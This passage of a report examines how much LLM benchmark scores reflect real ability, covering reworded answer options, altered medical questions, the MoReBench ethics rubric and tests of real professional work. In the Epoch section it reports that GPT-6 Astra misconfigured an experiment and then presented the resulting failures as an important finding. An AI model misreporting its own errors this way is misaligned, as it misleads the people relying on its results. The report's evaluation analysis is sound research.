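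$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_i \log P(a_i\mid q)$$

Here $q$ is the question and $a_i$ is the text of option $i$. A model can lose marks under this method because the examiner chose an unusual phrase. In one question about identifying minerals, the right option is "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile". A small model gave a higher probability to "Weigh the mineral", but it switched to the right option when that option was reworded as "Streak test", the usual name for this procedure.

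Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, had Anthropic's Claude write up to five other wordings of each answer option, then scored the option by the wording to which the tested model assigned the highest probability. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three large open models on MMLU, an exam that covers many academic and professional subjects.

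| Model | Original wording | Only the right option reworded | All options reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 48.6 | 61.4 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 54.6 | 66.1 | 55.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53.1 | 66.0 | 54.1 |

Rewording only the right option raised scores by 11 to 13 points. Rewording only the wrong options lowered scores, by about 12 or 13 points on school science questions for models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

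Janeiro and colleagues take such changes as a sign that models know more than their scores suggest. But an option with six wordings has six chances to contain the most probable text, so the scores in the middle column would rise even for a model that knew nothing about the subject. When every option had alternative wordings, the scores rose by only about a point.

A comparison of two small models is better evidence that phrasing matters. Researchers trained both on the same English documents, but had one model's copy translated into Spanish and back first. With the original answer options, the model trained on the untranslated text led by 2.3 points on a science test and 4.4 points on a test of everyday situations. When all the options were reworded, its lead on the science test shrank to 0.1 points, and the other model led by 1.3 points on the everyday situations test. Familiar phrasing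 seems to add a few points, and a model trained on one examiner's questions could gain that advantage on the examiner's next exam without knowing the subject any better.

None of these is a leading model today. An assistant that reasons before it chooses a letter may also depend less on the wording.

### Removing the right answer

Another way to alter a question is to remove the answer a model might recognise. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from a standard medical test and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". In their printed example, this replaces "Reassurance". A clinician checked the altered questions and confirmed the new option was correct in 68 of them. The researchers then asked six models to reason step by step through both versions.

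| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The paper's text and table disagree about which drops belong to Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o. This report uses the table's figures because they add up. In both versions, R1 and o3-mini, the two models trained to reason at length, had the smallest drops. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the sizes of the drops are weak evidence about current systems.

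The altered questions are harder than the originals, so Bedi and colleagues are too strict when they argue that a model that truly reasons should do equally well on both, because the medicine hasn't changed. To answer an original question, a model only has to find the best option, but to answer an altered one, it has to be confident that every remaining option is wrong. A doctor who has sat many exams might also hesitate, since examiners nearly always include the right answer in the list. The study tested no doctors, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from the harder format. Still, a model that had worked out the treatment before looking for it among the options would be unlikely to fall from 81 to 43 per cent.

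Mr Ahmed's case could be altered more precisely by having option A say that the doctor sees the son in a side room and promises to keep the diagnosis from his father. A model that always ranks the listening option first would still rank A first, even though A would now be one of the worst choices.

Altered questions also become familiar once developers train models on them. Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, therefore designed a benchmark that testers can regenerate. Like Bedi and colleagues, they describe models that do well on the multiple-choice exams for medical specialists but less well at complex medical reasoning.

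### What a model can learn from the options alone

A model can sometimes score above chance on a multiple-choice test without seeing the questions. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained the small model Qwen3-4B to pick the right answer from the options alone, then tested it on options it had not seen. It chose correctly 39 per cent of the time on MMLU, where guessing would give 25 per cent, and 41 per cent of the time on MMLU-Pro, where guessing would give about 10 per cent.

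Before this training, the same model scored 23 per cent on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, so practice on the format added 18 points. The options contain clues. GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the wrong ones, which may differ in style from the right ones. Such clues are hard to remove. Another team had filtered the HellaSwag test to reduce such problems, but after training, Qwen3-4B scored 93 per cent on the filtered version and 87 per cent on the original.

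These scores don't measure how often models use such clues in an ordinary test, because a model that can read the question may not need them. They are most worrying when a developer trains a model on the same exam whose scores it later reports. Training on mathematics traces, by contrast, couldn't have taught a model the habits of whoever wrote MMLU-Pro's wrong options.

Chandak and colleagues recommend removing the options and having a second model compare the written answer with the key, as Su and colleagues did in their training. On hard competition mathematics, where a program can check the answers, this method's agreement with the program was 0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.26 for multiple choice. Most of the grading errors in multiple choice came from giving credit to a model that couldn't produce the answer itself.

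Several models changed rank when they had to write their own answers. The researchers changed the test format, not the training, so the result doesn't show that practising a format changes the rankings. But an 18-point gain from practice is larger than many of the gaps between competing models, so a model that had practised could outscore a better one that hadn't.

### Marking the reasoning in an ethics case

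For *MoReBench* (2025), 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for judging how a model reasons about 1,000 dilemmas, whatever it concludes. In some dilemmas the model advises a person, for instance someone whose friend has cooked an unappealing meal to show they care. In others the model has to act, for instance as a research agent that could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules.

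Each dilemma has at least 20 criteria, and a second expert reviewed each set. The experts weighted every criterion from −3 (badly damages a response) to +3 (essential). In Mr Ahmed's case, noticing that nobody has asked him how much he wants to know might be weighted +3, and recommending lying to him might be weighted −3.

To check that the criteria didn't favour one verdict, the researchers had experts write good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that chance could easily explain.

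The table gives the percentage of criteria that models' reasoning traces satisfied. The weighing column covers criteria about how a trace combines competing considerations.

| Model | Finding the considerations | Weighing them | Practical help | Avoiding harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.0 | 64.7 | 63.1 | 84.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 63.6 | 57.4 | 56.6 | 82.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 58.9 | 53.0 | 71.1 | 85.5 |
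| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 51.5 | 67.6 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 52.8 | 43.3 | 32.3 | 82.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.1 | 26.9 | 29.4 | 79.7 |
| Average of 14 models | 52.7 | 47.9 | 50.1 | 81.1 |

The models scored highest on avoiding harm, which a trace can partly achieve by leaving things out, and lowest on weighing considerations. The paper's text gives an average of 41.5 for weighing considerations, but the scores in its table average 47.9. In a dilemma about AI chess tutors, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed that pupils who rely on a tutor may stop thinking for themselves and so play worse in their next tournament, a connection that GPT-5-mini made.

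Claude Opus 4.1 lost marks for reasoning that resembled the Shanghai students' exam habits. In one trace, it planned to give "a balanced analysis that considers multiple ethical frameworks" but didn't work out what the person could do. A much smaller Qwen model set out possible solutions and their consequences. The criteria for weighing and practical help can be used to identify responses that only promise to weigh both sides.

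The researchers also wrote criteria for reasoning within five moral theories. Models did best when told to reason as Kantians (65.9 per cent) or utilitarians (64.8), and worse with Aristotle's virtue ethics (58.0) and a theory that bases morality on bargaining between self-interested people (56.7). One suggested explanation is that academic writing discusses Kantian ethics and utilitarianism more. If that's right, models apply a moral theory better when they have read more worked examples of it, as students do better on the topics they have revised.

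### Whether mathematics scores predict moral reasoning

*MoReBench* found almost no relation between models' moral reasoning scores and their results in competition mathematics, programming, Humanity's Last Exam (a very hard test across many academic fields) or a popularity ranking of chatbots. The correlations ranged from −0.25 to 0.22. The paper concludes that skill in mathematics and code doesn't predict skill in moral reasoning.

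The data are too thin for that conclusion. With about 14 models, a test would often miss a true correlation of 0.5. The scores also depend heavily on how much of its thinking a model writes down. In every family of models tested, a smaller model beat the largest one, and the researchers suggest that larger models may work through more of a problem without writing it out. To allow for this, they also calculated a corrected score:

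$$\bar{s}_{\text{LC}}=\bar{s}\cdot\frac{1000}{l}$$

where $\bar{s}$ is a model's average score and $l$ is the average length of its responses in characters. A model that averages 4,000 characters keeps only a quarter of its score. After this correction, the largest model led in every family except Gemini. The corrected scores had no clear relation to mathematics or programming either, but the correction is so severe that it may mostly reward brevity.

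When a company kept its models' traces private, the researchers usually had to mark summaries instead. A summary can omit a consideration that was in the full trace, so Gemini's low scores may partly reflect how Google summarises. Newer models have also replaced all of those tested. The results are therefore better evidence that models can be good at mathematics but poor at weighing considerations than that the two skills are unrelated.

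A list of weighted criteria is a marking scheme, much like the one for a Chinese politics exam but without the official conclusion. If developers used it as a reward, models would learn to mention whatever tends to earn marks. This would be harder with a template, because the criteria are specific to each dilemma. But nearly 39 per cent of the criteria concern only whether the response identifies a consideration, so a long list of everything that might matter could earn many of those marks.

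The criteria could also help test whether models learn more from reasons than from examples of right conduct. A developer could train one copy of a model on the rankings in the doctors' practice paper and another on the rankings with their explanations, then give both copies new dilemmas. The second copy would probably mention more considerations, since its training examples did. If it also scored higher for weighing them, in responses of similar length, that would be stronger evidence that it had learned something from the reasons.

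### Work without an answer key

Paid work often requires someone to decide what the problem is and when the result is good enough. The Remote Labor Index measures this with real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human evaluators compare the model's work on each project with a paid professional's. The score is the share of projects in which the model's work is at least as good as the professional's.

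Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent on this index and 74.2 per cent, with tools, on Humanity's Last Exam. The 33-point gap doesn't measure how much of the exam score comes from exam technique, because percentages on two different tests aren't on the same scale. If the exam's makers added a few hundred harder questions, the gap could disappear without any change in the model. The two tests also cover different skills. A freelance animator needs to handle large files and professional software, which the exam doesn't test.

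Even a fair comparison wouldn't show what caused the gap, because we can't see how Fable 5.2 would have scored on either test if it had been trained on fewer exam questions.

The change over time is easier to interpret because the test stayed the same. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5 per cent of the projects to a professional standard. By November 2026, Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 per cent, and Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about 21 per cent. Evidently, models that do well on exams can also get much better at professional work.

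Better judgment may not explain all of that rise. Scale AI, which helped develop the index, examined the first agents' failed submissions and found that 45.6 per cent were below the quality a client would accept. But 35.7 per cent included incomplete or malformed work, such as videos cut short or empty folders. An agent can avoid many of these incomplete or malformed files by handling files more reliably.

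### Equal on benchmarks, unequal at work

The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's regular tasks, such as planning research and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October 2026 round with 65 per cent of the points on which Epoch would judge an employee. They did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on open-ended ones that involved judgment.

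GPT-6 Astra made an error of judgment while running a pilot experiment on other models. It set their output limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer, and then reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Exams give little practice in catching such a mistake, because a candidate can normally assume that the examiner's figures are sound. Fable 5.1, given many examples of Epoch's graphic style, produced a chart too cluttered to read easily. But it made basic charts well enough that Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it.

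In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent on the work tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2. The models tended to settle for their first attempt, had trouble picking out the main findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people.

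The 17-point difference is more informative than the gap between Fable's two scores, because both models did the same tasks and were about equal on benchmarks. It shows that benchmark scores leave out something that matters at work. It doesn't show that exam training caused the difference, since the two companies' models differ in many ways, including their data and size. The tasks also come from one small organisation, whose staff decide what counts as good.

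Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmark scores outpace economic effects. Benchmarks often measure progress between models rather than compare models with people, they tend to use tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for them, as a school might prepare a pupil for the SAT. Only the third is an effect of exam training, since the first two would produce a gap even without it.

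### A student drilled for programming contests

In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and runs SSI, used two imaginary students to explain why models do very well on tests but less well in practice. He was speaking to Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. One student practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves all the problems, memorises the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel both expected the second student to have the better career. Sutskever said models are like the first student "but even more", because developers collect every past contest problem and generate variations on them.

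He thought the tests might influence what models practise, because companies want good scores when they release a model and so may design training tasks that resemble the tests. He presented this as a likely explanation but gave no data. If he is right, this is another case of washback on developers.

The comparison is weaker evidence against practice than it first seems, because a student who reaches the same level in a hundredth of the time was probably more able to begin with. Sutskever says as much when he credits that student with having "it". The first student's career might have been worse without the 10,000 hours. The comparison does show that a high score is weaker evidence of wider ability when it took more practice to reach, as score inflation in schools also shows.

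Patel raised another difficulty by asking what the second student had been doing before the 100 hours. He suggested that a model's pretraining, its first stage of learning from a huge amount of ordinary text, might be like getting 10,000 hours of practice without extra work. Sutskever replied that he didn't think pretraining had a human counterpart. If he is right, the comparison with a drilled student leaves out most of what a model has learned from.

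Experiments give stronger evidence because they can compare two copies of a model that start with the same ability. When Ren and colleagues trained one copy on mathematics, it also improved at science and programming if the training went on long enough. Anthropic has since reported that Fable 5.2 and its less restricted version solved two open problems in black hole physics during testing, and no collection of past exam papers could have contained those solutions. Together with the rise on the Remote Labor Index, these results make it hard to maintain that heavily trained models are limited to the kinds of problem they practised.

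These results don't refute Sutskever's underlying claim that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". The claim is about how much a learner gets from each example, and a model could learn little from each one but still become good at many kinds of work by practising them all. Patel described this as one way forward, with developers continually adding new kinds of training task. It would work least well for tasks that nobody can write a reliable grader for. To write one for advice to the villagers, developers would have to know what the villagers should do.
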